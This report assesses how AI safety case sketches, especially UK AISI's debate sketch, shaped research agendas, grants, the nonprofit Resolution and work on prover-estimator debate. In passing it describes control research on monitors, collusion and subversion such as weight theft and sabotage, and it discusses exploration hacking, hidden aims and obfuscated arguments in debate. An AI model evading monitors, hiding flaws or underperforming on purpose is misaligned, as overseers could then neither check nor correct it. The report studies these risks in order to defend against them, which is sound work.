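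### What AISI planned before and after

UK AISI said in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published in March 2025, that it would break alignment down into a mapped set of problems and direct money and effort towards them. This is essentially the method of the May agenda, but the March text never mentions safety cases.

AISI's research agenda also contains much of the debate sketch's structure. AISI wrote that alignment methods had to solve three problems together: rewarding behaviour that humans cannot efficiently judge, preventing the errors left after training from forming a harmful pattern, and getting the model to perform at its best. The sketch addresses the same three problems in its claims about rewarding correct answers, tolerating a few errors and playing the debate game well.

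The clearest change was in the success test for exploration. In March, AISI wanted to bring out a model's maximum performance at helping humans supervise other AI, to reduce unforeseen errors. By May, it wanted evidence that a model had explored enough for training to converge, because AISI's proofs about honesty would apply only after convergence. A method could greatly improve performance without providing that evidence.

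The May plan was also narrower. The Alignment Team chose to focus on honesty and on "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will produce some property if it has enough resources, such as time and good human data. Separate evidence would have to show that real training comes close. The team saw this as a middle course between testing current models, which may reveal too little about future ones, and giving a full formal proof about a model, which may be impossible in practice. Part of the difference from March may be due to length, because the March text was a short post aimed partly at job applicants.

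Outside alignment, the sketches have influenced AISI's plans unevenly. UK AISI says in *Our Research Agenda*, the full document from May 2025, that safety case research helps it prioritise experiments. Its Autonomous Systems team uses sketches to identify abilities that would defeat future control measures, then builds tests for those abilities. The team also uses older techniques from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis.

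The Control team says it drafts sketches to find promising research directions, and gives the control sketch as an example. Yet its plans closely resemble those in the March text. Both documents propose linear probes (simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity), groups of monitors, hierarchical auditing and measures against collusion, in almost the same words. Both call for studies of human auditors and for test environments that resemble the systems of leading AI companies. The May agenda adds four kinds of subversion to test: stealing model weights, stealing secrets, running unauthorised copies of a model and sabotaging safety research. The control sketch dates from early 2025, so the March plans may reflect it, but nothing in the March text indicates this.

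The cyber misuse section of AISI's research agenda includes plans that would help to answer whether test scores predict real harm, a gap in the institute's 2024 hacking template. AISI wanted to compare model results with human baselines, and to study how much better less skilled people do at cyber tasks with AI than with the internet alone. Oddly, the section does not mention safety cases. The team may have taken its questions from elsewhere or seen no need to cite the institute's own template.

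### Agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Singapore

Anthropic published its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* in January 2025, two months after its three sketches. The company asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they considered important, then sorted the answers into categories. It wanted to help researchers find work that they could do now and that AI developers would later find useful. This procedure differs from AISI's because a survey of staff collects whatever they already care about. Anthropic's account of how it made the list does not mention the sketches, though some of the staff may well have had them in mind.

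Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* came out in April 2025, a month before the debate sketch, so it cannot be a response to the published sketch. In the sketch, Buhl and colleagues cite the paper for the name "incentives argument", meaning an argument that good performance in training implies approximate alignment.

Google DeepMind had connections to the sketches through its staff. David Lindner, a core contributor to the paper, had co-written the 2024 scheming sketch with Balesni and others. Jonah Brown-Cohen, another core contributor, had published a paper on debate with Irving in 2023 and, according to Pfau, was leading the work on the protocol that the debate sketch uses. Zachary Kenton, also a core contributor, had published experiments on debate in 2024. Buhl and colleagues cite these experiments among the evidence that the benefits of debate had not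 yet extended to cases where the debaters know little more than the judge.

The Google DeepMind paper is mostly about technical methods for preventing misuse and misalignment, and it briefly outlines how developers could combine those methods into safety cases. It builds on research that several of its authors had been doing for years. The safety case gave that research a common purpose, but there is no clear sign that it changed the questions they studied.

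*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has the widest backing of these agendas and probably the weakest connection to the sketches. A committee of eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, drafted it for a conference on 26 April 2025. More than 100 participants from 11 countries gave feedback before it came out on 8 May. The committee combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other sources, including the Anthropic and Google DeepMind agendas. It took AISI's priorities from a list the institute had written for a grant programme, not from the agenda AISI published that same week.

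The document mentions safety cases three times, each time citing the general papers by Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. It presents safety cases as a way to combine evidence from risk assessments, tests of whether a system meets its specification, and interpretability. But these were already standard research topics and appeared in the lists that the committee was combining. The participants included AISI staff and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a co-author of the scheming sketch, so people who knew the sketches well had a chance to comment. How much their comments changed the document is unknown.

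### Grades

The full AISI agenda gets separate grades for its parts, because the evidence differs so much between teams.

| Agenda | Connection to a sketch | Main change or addition | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's March 2025 direction | None stated | A plan to map and fund alignment problems | Unlinked |
| Alignment Team agenda, May 2025 | The team says that the debate sketch formed its basis | A new success test for exploration and a detailed problem list | Rescoped |
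| Full AISI agenda, May 2025: control | The team says that it uses sketches and describes one | Four kinds of subversion to test, in a plan otherwise close to March's | Relabelled |
| Full AISI agenda, May 2025: cyber misuse | None stated, despite AISI's own template | Studies of human users and baselines | Unlinked |
| Anthropic's recommendations, January 2025 | None in the account of how Anthropic made the list | A sorted collection of staff suggestions | Unlinked |
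| Google DeepMind's approach, April 2025 | Shared authors and a citation of AISI's 2024 statement | An outline of how existing methods could support safety cases | Relabelled |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Citations of general papers on safety cases | Broad international support for existing priorities | Unlinked |

The Alignment Team's grade is the most borderline. The March text already had most of the structure, and the same people wrote the sketch and the agenda, which could justify a grade of "relabelled". The grade is higher than that because the test for exploration changed. It falls short of "redirected" because the team was already planning to work on debate and had not yet acted on its plan to bring in outside specialists.

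AISI does not seem to have revised either of its May 2025 documents in 2026. The full agenda still lists a debate sketch as forthcoming, though the sketch came out the same week as the agenda. The Alignment Team said it would keep its problem list up to date, but the list still describes a proof for the new debate protocol as unpublished. Google DeepMind's April paper was still the company's public alignment agenda when *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* surveyed the field.

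A published plan is weak evidence of what researchers went on to do. Organisations use agendas to recruit staff and attract partners, so they have reason to include more work than they can carry out. The Alignment Team admitted that many of its problems were "not concrete enough to work on yet", even though the method is supposed to produce well-defined problems. Agendas can also omit important work. AISI says that it cannot publish all its research objectives because some are too sensitive. No agenda records which projects lost staff or money to make room for the new ones, and a grade of "redirected" would require that evidence.

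## Funding calls, grants and a new research organisation

The Alignment Team planned to pay specialists from other fields to fill the gaps in its sketches. UK AISI gave it a way to do so on 30 July 2025 by opening the Alignment Project, an international grant programme, less than three months after Buhl and colleagues published the debate sketch. Grants are better evidence of priorities than research agendas, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another. They can still mislead if recipients only relabel existing work.

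### The July 2025 call

UK AISI and its partners offered more than £15 million, mostly in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The partners included Anthropic and ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. Winners could also receive computing time, and companies could take venture capital.

The new programme, worth roughly $20 million, was large for alignment research at the time. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But ARIA was already spending £59 million on its own programme, Safeguarded AI.

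The government hardly used the sketches to present the programme. Its official notice, *The Alignment Project*, never mentions safety cases. It contains two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. In the notice, the government invites experts in the subject as well as "researchers across many fields who may have never considered this topic before", which fits the Alignment Team's plan to bring in outsiders.

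The sketches appear only in the detailed research questions. UK AISI sorted these by academic discipline so that a complexity theorist or a cognitive scientist could easily find the relevant part. UK AISI said many of the alignment questions were about debate because its teams and their collaborators had worked on it, and warned applicants not to read this as a ranking. It had also deliberately chosen areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated.

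### From the open problems to the research questions

Two parts of the call cite the debate sketch, one on complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires) and one on learning theory (the mathematics of what a system learns from its training). Together they repeat, sometimes in almost identical wording, all seven theoretical problems that the UK AISI Alignment Team had listed in May and two more that the team had borrowed from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

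| Open problem in May | Version in the July call | Change |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately a debater must estimate probabilities | The same question | Almost none |
| Theorems that turn unstable computations into stable ones | The same question, with error correction in computers as an example | Almost none |
| Debate protocols that withstand systematic human error | The same question | Almost none |
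| Whether avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability | The same question, with a note on an unrealistic assumption in the current proof | Slightly more detail |
| A formal definition of honesty | A separate topic with a candidate definition | Much more detail |
| Unexploitable search | A separate topic with a possible method and its main flaw | Much more detail |
| Learning theory for eliciting bad contexts | The same question, and another about a simplified mathematical setting | More detail |
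| Model organisms and measurements of exploration hacking | A debate protocol that provably prevents it | Adds a theoretical version |
| Tests of debate with people | Human trials of oversight protocols in general | Broader |

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* turned some of the short problems from May into questions that a specialist could start work on. The team had wanted a definition of honesty that was weaker than correctness, and it now proposed one in which no small circuit (a simple model of a fast program) can do much better than chance at telling the correct runs of a computation from the incorrect ones. Roughly, the model may be wrong, but not in a way that would be easy to spot. This definition would help on questions that have no perfect answer, where the existing theorems guarantee nothing and a debate could produce any answer.

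The questions on unexploitable search are similarly specific. A developer could require every answer to have a certain hash value, a short code computed from the text. This would leave a model with a hidden aim fewer acceptable answers to choose from. But the model could reword its preferred answer until the hash matched, so researchers would need a way to restrict the substance of an answer as well as its wording.

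UK AISI listed ten questions about improving debate protocols, at most half of which come from the problems in the sketch. Four closely repeat problems from May, and a fifth is about finding a protocol that prevents exploration hacking. Three others come from the proof behind the new protocol, prover-estimator debate, which the team had not yet published when it wrote the agenda. The first is whether the estimator, the debater that assigns probabilities to claims, needs an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. The second is how to restore the counterarguments that the new protocol leaves out, and the third is whether the results carry over to methods that reason explicitly with probabilities, such as those of Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues.

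The sketch had a clearer influence on the learning theory questions. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* fills a hole in the May list, which had no problem about behaviour changing in deployment. Three of its questions cite the debate sketch directly:

- whether learning theory can detect that training has got stuck at a local minimum, a poor stopping point that small changes cannot improve
- how to keep a model's error rate at ε after deployment
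- how to limit what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases, when it is wrong

Another question, on high-stakes settings, is whether developers could apply methods like online training to a model's candidate actions before the model takes one. Buhl and colleagues had named high-stakes settings as a gap. Counting the complexity theory questions, the call covers all four claims in the sketch.

Many other questions come from general machine learning theory or older alignment research, not from a sketch. Applicants could ask why certain batch sizes work well in training, whether the order of the training data changes a model's behaviour, or how quickly a model forgets its safety training as it learns from users. They could also work on agent foundations, the theory of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about.

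A few topics start from the debate problems and go well beyond them. For example, prover-estimator debate assumes that some pieces of evidence are independent. UK AISI asked more generally how to tell whether pieces of evidence from an AI are independent. It noted that human biases are correlated across judges and over time, so the question is also relevant to the gap on systematic human error.

The same institute wrote both documents, so the large amount of identical text, usually strong evidence of influence, mostly shows that the Alignment Team carried on with its plan. It also confirms one link in the chain that Mayne would ask for, since a funder took questions from a sketch and offered money for answers.

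### Who applied and who won

In February 2026, UK AISI announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the programme had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute had also joined. Total funding had reached £27 million, or about £450,000 per project if all of it went to the 60 projects.

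AISI assigned a research sponsor to each shortlisted applicant, and the two spent three or four weeks refining the proposal's scope, methods and budget. A sponsor could have persuaded an applicant to change their question or success test, which a grade of "rescoped" requires. The drafts that would show whether this happened are private. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final applications.

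The rules did less to prevent relabelling. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver as the criteria. UK AISI particularly welcomed proposals in its priority areas but also accepted other topics. The innovation criterion required more than incremental improvement on existing work, which should have excluded some projects that changed only their justification. But none of the criteria concerned whether the research would have happened without the grant.

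UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, gives two more reasons for doubt. UK AISI let researchers it had turned down for its two earlier grant programmes reuse their old applications, and encouraged them to apply. Some of the 800 proposals may therefore have existed in some form before the call, and perhaps before the debate sketch. UK AISI also refused to pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. An established economist could still move into alignment, but someone without a research record was unlikely to win a grant.

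The Alignment Project usually capped grants at £1 million, or about $1.3 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. That is about a third of Myers's figure for a substantial change of direction in biomedicine. Even if AI theorists change direction more easily than biomedical researchers, grants of this size seem more likely to pay specialists to adjust their work than to bring in people from distant fields.

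### Five of the sixty projects

UK AISI's announcement links to a full list of winners, but the codes below cover only five of the 60 projects. Three are described in the announcement and two in Stanford's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A project is a "direct" match if its description says it will supply the evidence or method needed to fill a named gap. It is "adjacent" if it studies a similar difficulty but its description doesn't say it will fill the gap. The codes are based only on topic, so they don't show whether the researchers had read a sketch.

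| Project | Plan | Nearest named gap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Build a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read | 5: faithful written reasoning | Adjacent |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Model how an AI adapts to its users and what developers should let it remember | None | None |
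| Precision optimisation (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution | 6: exploration hacking | Adjacent |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | Describe mathematically how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system | 2: realistic model organisms | Adjacent |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Johari and Van Roy) | Find out what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences | 8: systematic human error | Adjacent |

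Four of the five are only adjacent to a gap, and the fifth matches none. Even "adjacent" is a fairly generous label. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli want to predict which solution a training run will settle on, which could help a developer show that debate training reached the right equilibrium. But the sketch also needs a defence against exploration hacking, and predictable training may not provide one.

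These counts cannot show how much of the £27 million went to named gaps. UK AISI chose its three examples to illustrate the programme's range, and Stanford was promoting its own faculty. Even a random sample of five projects would be too small for a reliable estimate. If 26 of the 60 projects were direct matches, about one such sample in twenty would include none of them.

LawZero's project is the clearest case of a grant supporting existing work. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit, and the Alignment Team had named his Scientist AI as an existing research agenda in May 2025, nine months before UK AISI announced the grants. Two questions in the July call were about Bengio's approach. His research therefore seems to have influenced the call at least as much as the call influenced his research. Bengio is one of the programme's UK AISI expert advisers, and the institute said it would consider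 conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. The grant may well have made the project larger or faster, but there is no sign that it changed the research question.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT look more like the outsiders whom the Alignment Team hoped to attract. They are economists who study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. UK AISI presented their project as an application of tools from this work to alignment, which suggests that alignment was new to them, but it did not say whether they had worked on it before. One of their topics is "memory design". A developer can deliberately make an AI system forget things, which an employer cannot do to a human worker, and this may offer new ways to shape the system's behaviour.

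The debate sketch relies on something similar when the company resets the datacentre after each task. But Buhl and colleagues did not ask for a theory of forgetting, and UK AISI did not connect the project to a sketch. So the grant may have brought two prominent economists into the field, but their problem does not seem to have come from the sketch.

Ganguli had received alignment funding before. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists him among the researchers who shared $16.6 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Roger Grosse, who later wrote Anthropic's three sketches, is on the same list. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed the training method before the grant, and UK AISI's money will pay for Ganguli and Silverstein to test it at a larger scale.

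All five projects count as "unlinked", because neither UK AISI nor Stanford connected any of them to a sketch. Some of the researchers may have cited the debate sketch in their applications, which would change how their projects are classified.

### Would AISI have funded alignment anyway?

AISI was giving grants before it had an alignment sketch. It announced its first programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at the Seoul AI Summit in May 2024, three months before its statement on safety cases. The programme later funded 20 projects on how AI could disrupt infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security. UK AISI's *Grants* describes both programmes without mentioning safety cases.

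The Challenge Fund asked for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is close to the test for redirected work. AISI dropped this requirement from the published criteria for the larger programme. It might have been hard to enforce, since every applicant has a reason to say that their work depends on the grant, but it would at least have made applicants describe what they would do without the money.

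Given these earlier programmes, the debate sketch is unlikely to have caused the Alignment Project. UK AISI had also announced in March 2025 that it would fund work on a mapped set of alignment problems. Political interest was growing too, and the White House had called for similar funding a week before the British launch. The sketch more plausibly influenced what the money was for. Without it, AISI would probably still have sought research on debate, but might not have asked how to keep a model's error rate low after deployment.

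### The second round

UK AISI promised in its February announcement to open a second round that summer, and repeated the plan in March on a page titled *Our priority research areas*. At the end of May, its grants page listed only the Challenge Fund and the Systemic Safety Grants. By 13 August 2026, the programme's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, carried a notice that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes.

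The notice gives no reason. One possible reason is that the people who ran the programme were leaving, since several members of the Alignment Team founded a new organisation in 2026. The timing would also fit a budget decision or a wish to see results from the first 60 projects before funding more.

The change leaves the Alignment Team's method only partly tested. A second call could have dropped the problems that the first grantees had solved and offered more money for those nobody had taken up. That would have made it much easier to tell whether the institute was funding work on gaps in an argument or supporting good alignment research in general.

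### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving leads the new organisation, Resolution, a nonprofit that launched as Sequent. Its founders include Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI, and four people from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, approved a $160 million grant to Resolution. That is more than four times the value of the Alignment Project's first round, again at Transformer's exchange rate. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs.

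Much of Resolution's planned research continues its founders' work at AISI. In their launch post, the founders describe asymptotic guarantees, with debate as the example, in very similar terms to the May 2025 agenda. They say a method like debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the equilibria where it is safe. In the debate sketch, the first claim a developer has to defend is also that training can reach them. However, safety cases and sketches do not appear in the main text of the post or in the funding statement.

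The founders had also changed their minds about how to organise research, or at least about which part of it to prioritise. In May 2025 the Alignment Team wanted outside specialists to solve its open problems separately. A year later, Irving, Pfau and their co-founders argued for putting researchers from different areas in one building, because they expect results in one area to fill gaps in another. They also think superintelligence might arrive within a few years, so groups in separate organisations that shared ideas every six months would have time for very few exchanges.

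These two views are partly compatible. Resolution has a small budget for grants to other groups, and its founders still hope to pass well-defined problems between fields. But most of the new money will pay for an in-house team, not for the outside specialists who were central to the 2025 plan. The founders do not say whether their experience with the Alignment Project influenced this choice. Most of that project's grants had probably been running for only a few months.

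The founders say they started Resolution because they believe AI models have become good enough at mathematics and programming to do a large part of the research. Their main example from mathematics is the recent disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. They also expect theory to benefit more from automation than other alignment research does, because a proof gives researchers a way to check an AI system's work.

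In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking gives different reasons for the funding, namely that transformative AI may arrive soon and that other donors may be about to enter the field. The organisation wants safety groups to be large enough to use the new donors' money well. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The Resolution grant is almost as large as the 2024 total.

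Other groups received large grants in the same period, which makes it harder to attribute this money to the sketch. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI and had no part in the debate sketch. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that would encourage other mathematicians to work on AI safety. That approval came 12 days after the first conversation, compared with six weeks for Resolution. With so much new money available, Irving and his colleagues could probably have raised a large sum without having written a safety case.

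The sketch may also have contributed a good deal to Resolution's founding indirectly, if it brought AISI and Timaeus together. In its May agenda, the Alignment Team had already pointed to singular learning theory, which Timaeus pioneered in alignment, as a possible source of evidence that debate training has converged. The founders say their work together while at AISI and Timaeus was one of the main reasons they joined forces. But they don't say when that collaboration began or what prompted it, and Irving had been looking for methods of this kind since at least January 2025, when he co-wrote the post on eliciting bad contexts.

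### Grading the programmes

| Programme | Connection to a sketch | Main change | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project: debate questions | The call cites the debate sketch and repeats the Alignment Team's problems | New questions about deployment and high-stakes settings | Rescoped |
| Alignment Project: questions with no source in a sketch | None stated | A wider range of disciplines | Unlinked |
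| Five described grants | None stated | At least two support existing work | Unlinked |
| Systemic Safety Grants | None stated | None traceable to a sketch | Unlinked |
| Challenge Fund | None stated | None traceable to a sketch | Unlinked |
| Resolution | Shared founders and problems, but no mention of the sketches | A much larger budget and a new emphasis on automation | Relabelled |

Resolution is an unusual fit for its grade. Its founders kept much of their research but stopped using safety cases to justify it, whereas researchers who relabel their work usually adopt a fashionable justification. "Unlinked" would also be defensible, since the founders do not cite the sketches, but two of them helped write the debate sketch and are still working on problems from it.

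The debate questions come closest to "redirected", because public money was available for anyone who could answer them. No winner is known to have taken up one of those questions because of the call, though the 55 projects that these codes leave out may well include one. A single case would be enough to raise the grade, such as a theorist new to alignment who applied with a proposal on prover-estimator debate and put another project aside to do it.

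## Proofs and experiments on the debate sketch's open problems

When Buhl and colleagues published the debate sketch, the proof behind it was unpublished and the new kind of debate was untested. Researchers have since published the proof, corrected it and tried to train models with the method. UK AISI announced the winners of its Alignment Project grants only in February 2026, so those grants could have funded few of these results.

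### The obfuscated arguments problem

In a recursive debate, one debater answers a question and breaks the argument for that answer into steps. The other debater picks a step to challenge, and they repeat the process until a step is simple enough for a human judge to check. An honest challenger should win by picking the flawed step each time, but it may not be able to do this if it can tell that a flaw exists but can't find it.

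Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime, when it is actually 89 × 97. If a number this size isn't prime, its smallest factor above 1 is at most 92, so Alice splits her claim into four: no number from 2 to 25 divides 8,633, none from 26 to 50 does, none from 51 to 75 does, and none from 76 to 92 does. Only the last claim is false, and her opponent, Bob, could find it with a calculator.

If 8,633 is replaced with the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors, which is why RSA encryption is secure. Bob can still run the Miller-Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. So he knows that one of Alice's claims is false, but he can only guess which one, and he will usually pick a true claim and lose. If Alice makes ten claims in each of three rounds and only one path leads to the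 flaw, Bob will find it about once in 1,000 debates.

The judge can't side with Bob just because he insists there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument.

Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, five years before the sketch. Irving, who had hired her at OpenAI, recounted her work in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Barnes had people debate physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several flaws in the rules, but couldn't stop debaters from winning with complicated false arguments in which neither side could locate the error. Her experiments gave some evidence that obfuscated arguments arise in practice, well before UK AISI listed that as an open question.

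### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false step. He only has to give reasonable probabilities, and Alice has to show that they are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
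2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the smaller questions, including how those answers depend on each other.
4. A computer draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the larger question. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
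5. Alice picks one of the smaller questions, and the two of them repeat the process on it.
6. In the last round, a human judge answers the remaining question, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob was from the judge's answer.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Her reward in each round is:

s⁻ᵏ × a × (m − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability and m is 1 if the sampled answers (or the judge) imply "yes" and 0 if they imply "no". Alice's claim about Bob's error, a, is −1 for "too high", +1 for "too low" and 0 for "about right". The number of rounds left is k, and s measures how fragile an argument may be. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it ρ, a letter that the sketch uses for something else.)

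Suppose Bob first said 70%, but his answers to the smaller questions imply 40%. If Alice said "too high", she can expect to gain −1 × (0.4 − 0.7) = 0.3 before scaling. If she said "too low", she can expect to lose 0.3. With s = 4, the last round counts in full, the one before it counts a quarter as much, and the one before that a sixteenth. An honest Alice may lose points if Bob lies consistently for several rounds, but she can recover because the judge's answer exposes him in the last round, which counts the most.

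In the prime number example, Bob can now say that the number has no chance of being prime, and that each of the four ranges has a 25% chance of containing the smallest factor. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She picks a range and splits it into four again, and Bob gives each new range a 1 in 16 chance. If Alice has no idea where the factor is, her gains and losses from betting against these numbers cancel out on average.

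That leaves one small reward from the start of the debate, which Alice receives if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. As far as she can tell, Bob's probabilities are correct on average, so she does best by answering truthfully.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can correctly answer every smaller question and her argument is stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/sᵈ⁺¹ however clever Bob is, where d is the number of times the debate breaks a question down. Second, if she often answers falsely, some version of Bob can keep her average reward clearly below that level while using only moderately more computation than she does.

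An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cannot cause a much larger error in its conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion must change with probability at most sδ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a majority of scientific studies. If 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. A shared flaw could always make a random ten of them wrong, while each supporting study would have only a 25% chance of being wrong. The conclusion would then always fail even though each supporting study was 75% reliable, so s is 4. In a proof with 60 steps that must all hold, the conclusion could always fail even if each step had only a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong, so s is 60.

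A dishonest Bob can exploit fragile arguments like the second by spreading a little doubt over every step and claiming that the conclusion is false, just as an honest Bob does against a dishonest Alice. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since Alice shouldn't gain from a false answer, even though she might lose with a correct one.

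A second theorem guarantees that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. But the assumptions are demanding. With s = 4 and three levels of questions, a guarantee of 95% requires each assumption to hold on all but about one question in 25,600. The limit on Bob's computation also grows roughly eightfold with each extra question in a round, so Alice can't present him with dozens at once.

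The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers at every step, and nobody has those for hard questions, so a developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

The theorem in the first version, from June 2025, was also wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, when it should have limited the error in each smaller answer separately. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and fixed the mistake and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version is dated 23 July 2026. The debate sketch, the Alignment Team's agenda and the Alignment Project's call all came out before the correction, so for a year the plan relied on a theorem that was false as stated.

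### What the sketch added to the proof

The work on the proof began before the sketch. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol that avoided obfuscation by making debaters write out their entire argument, which is impractical for very long arguments. In June of that year, almost eleven months before the sketch, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) described "recent and ongoing work" on extending this model and on how the extensions related to obfuscated arguments.

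The finished paper presents the sketch at the end, to show how the protocol could fit into a full safety case with "a lot more holes to fill". The acknowledgements thank Marie Buhl for discussing that connection. There is no sign that the sketch changed the theorem or the test of success, so the proof counts as "relabelled". That label sounds harsher than it should, because most of the influence was from the protocol to the sketch, which took its structure from the protocol.

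The three researchers who corrected the theorem look more like the outside specialists the Alignment Team wanted to recruit. But a Coefficient Giving grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported Li, and the US National Science Foundation supported Xun. The three may simply have read the 2025 paper and noticed a problem, so their contribution is classified as "unlinked".

Barnes doubted that the protocol solved the problem she had described. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments were a problem for methods of this kind. Her original question was how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol that rejects any argument that might be obfuscated avoids accepting the dishonest ones,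 but it doesn't tell the two apart. Irving seems to have come close to this view. In the 2026 interview, he said that there was still no good solution and that other methods of supervising advanced AI could run into the same problem.

How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving said they had proved that stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, using a majority-vote method that goes back to John von Neumann. This partly answers the Alignment Team's question about making unstable arguments stable, although the post predates the correction to the definition of stability. It is also still hard in practice to know whether the evidence is independent.

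### Training models to debate

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Hannah Guan and Charles Hou of Harvard describe their study as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading test. The prover and the estimator began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Two commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

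Guan and Hou ran up to 100 training rounds, with three debates per question in each round. They trained the estimator every round to give more accurate probabilities, and the prover every fifth round to earn more reward. They also ran debates on 300 held-out questions without any training, for comparison.

Neither model learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Its prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the smaller claims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept guessing close to 50%. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds and did no better.

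Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not produce behaviour that models can learn. They call the failure structural rather than an effect of scale, but their experiment can't really show this. Their own list of limitations includes small models, short debates and noisy rewards, any of which could explain why the prover learned nothing. They also changed the game by training the estimator on the judge's verdicts, whereas in the theorem the estimator loses what the prover gains. They do not claim to have refuted the protocol, and they did not measure obfuscation.

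The result is still relevant to the sketch's first claim, that training taught the model to play well. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator first and then freezing it while the prover learns. That might help to find out what went wrong, but it looks risky as a way to train a trustworthy system. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent and then plays badly against strong ones. A prover could learn to exploit a frozen estimator in the same way.

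Guan and Hou cite the debate sketch as having proposed this kind of training without trying it, which is a closer connection than an ordinary citation. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues had also asked for experiments, and the protocol was an obvious thing to test once it was public. Guan and Hou list no earlier debate research of their own and no source of funding. The study is therefore "unlinked", though that would change if either student said the sketch had given them the idea.

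Researchers may have to wait for better models to test for obfuscation, or run the tests with people instead. According to Irving, current models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial argument, while people can keep going for hours. Experiments with models that can't follow a long argument are unlikely to show whether long arguments hide mistakes.

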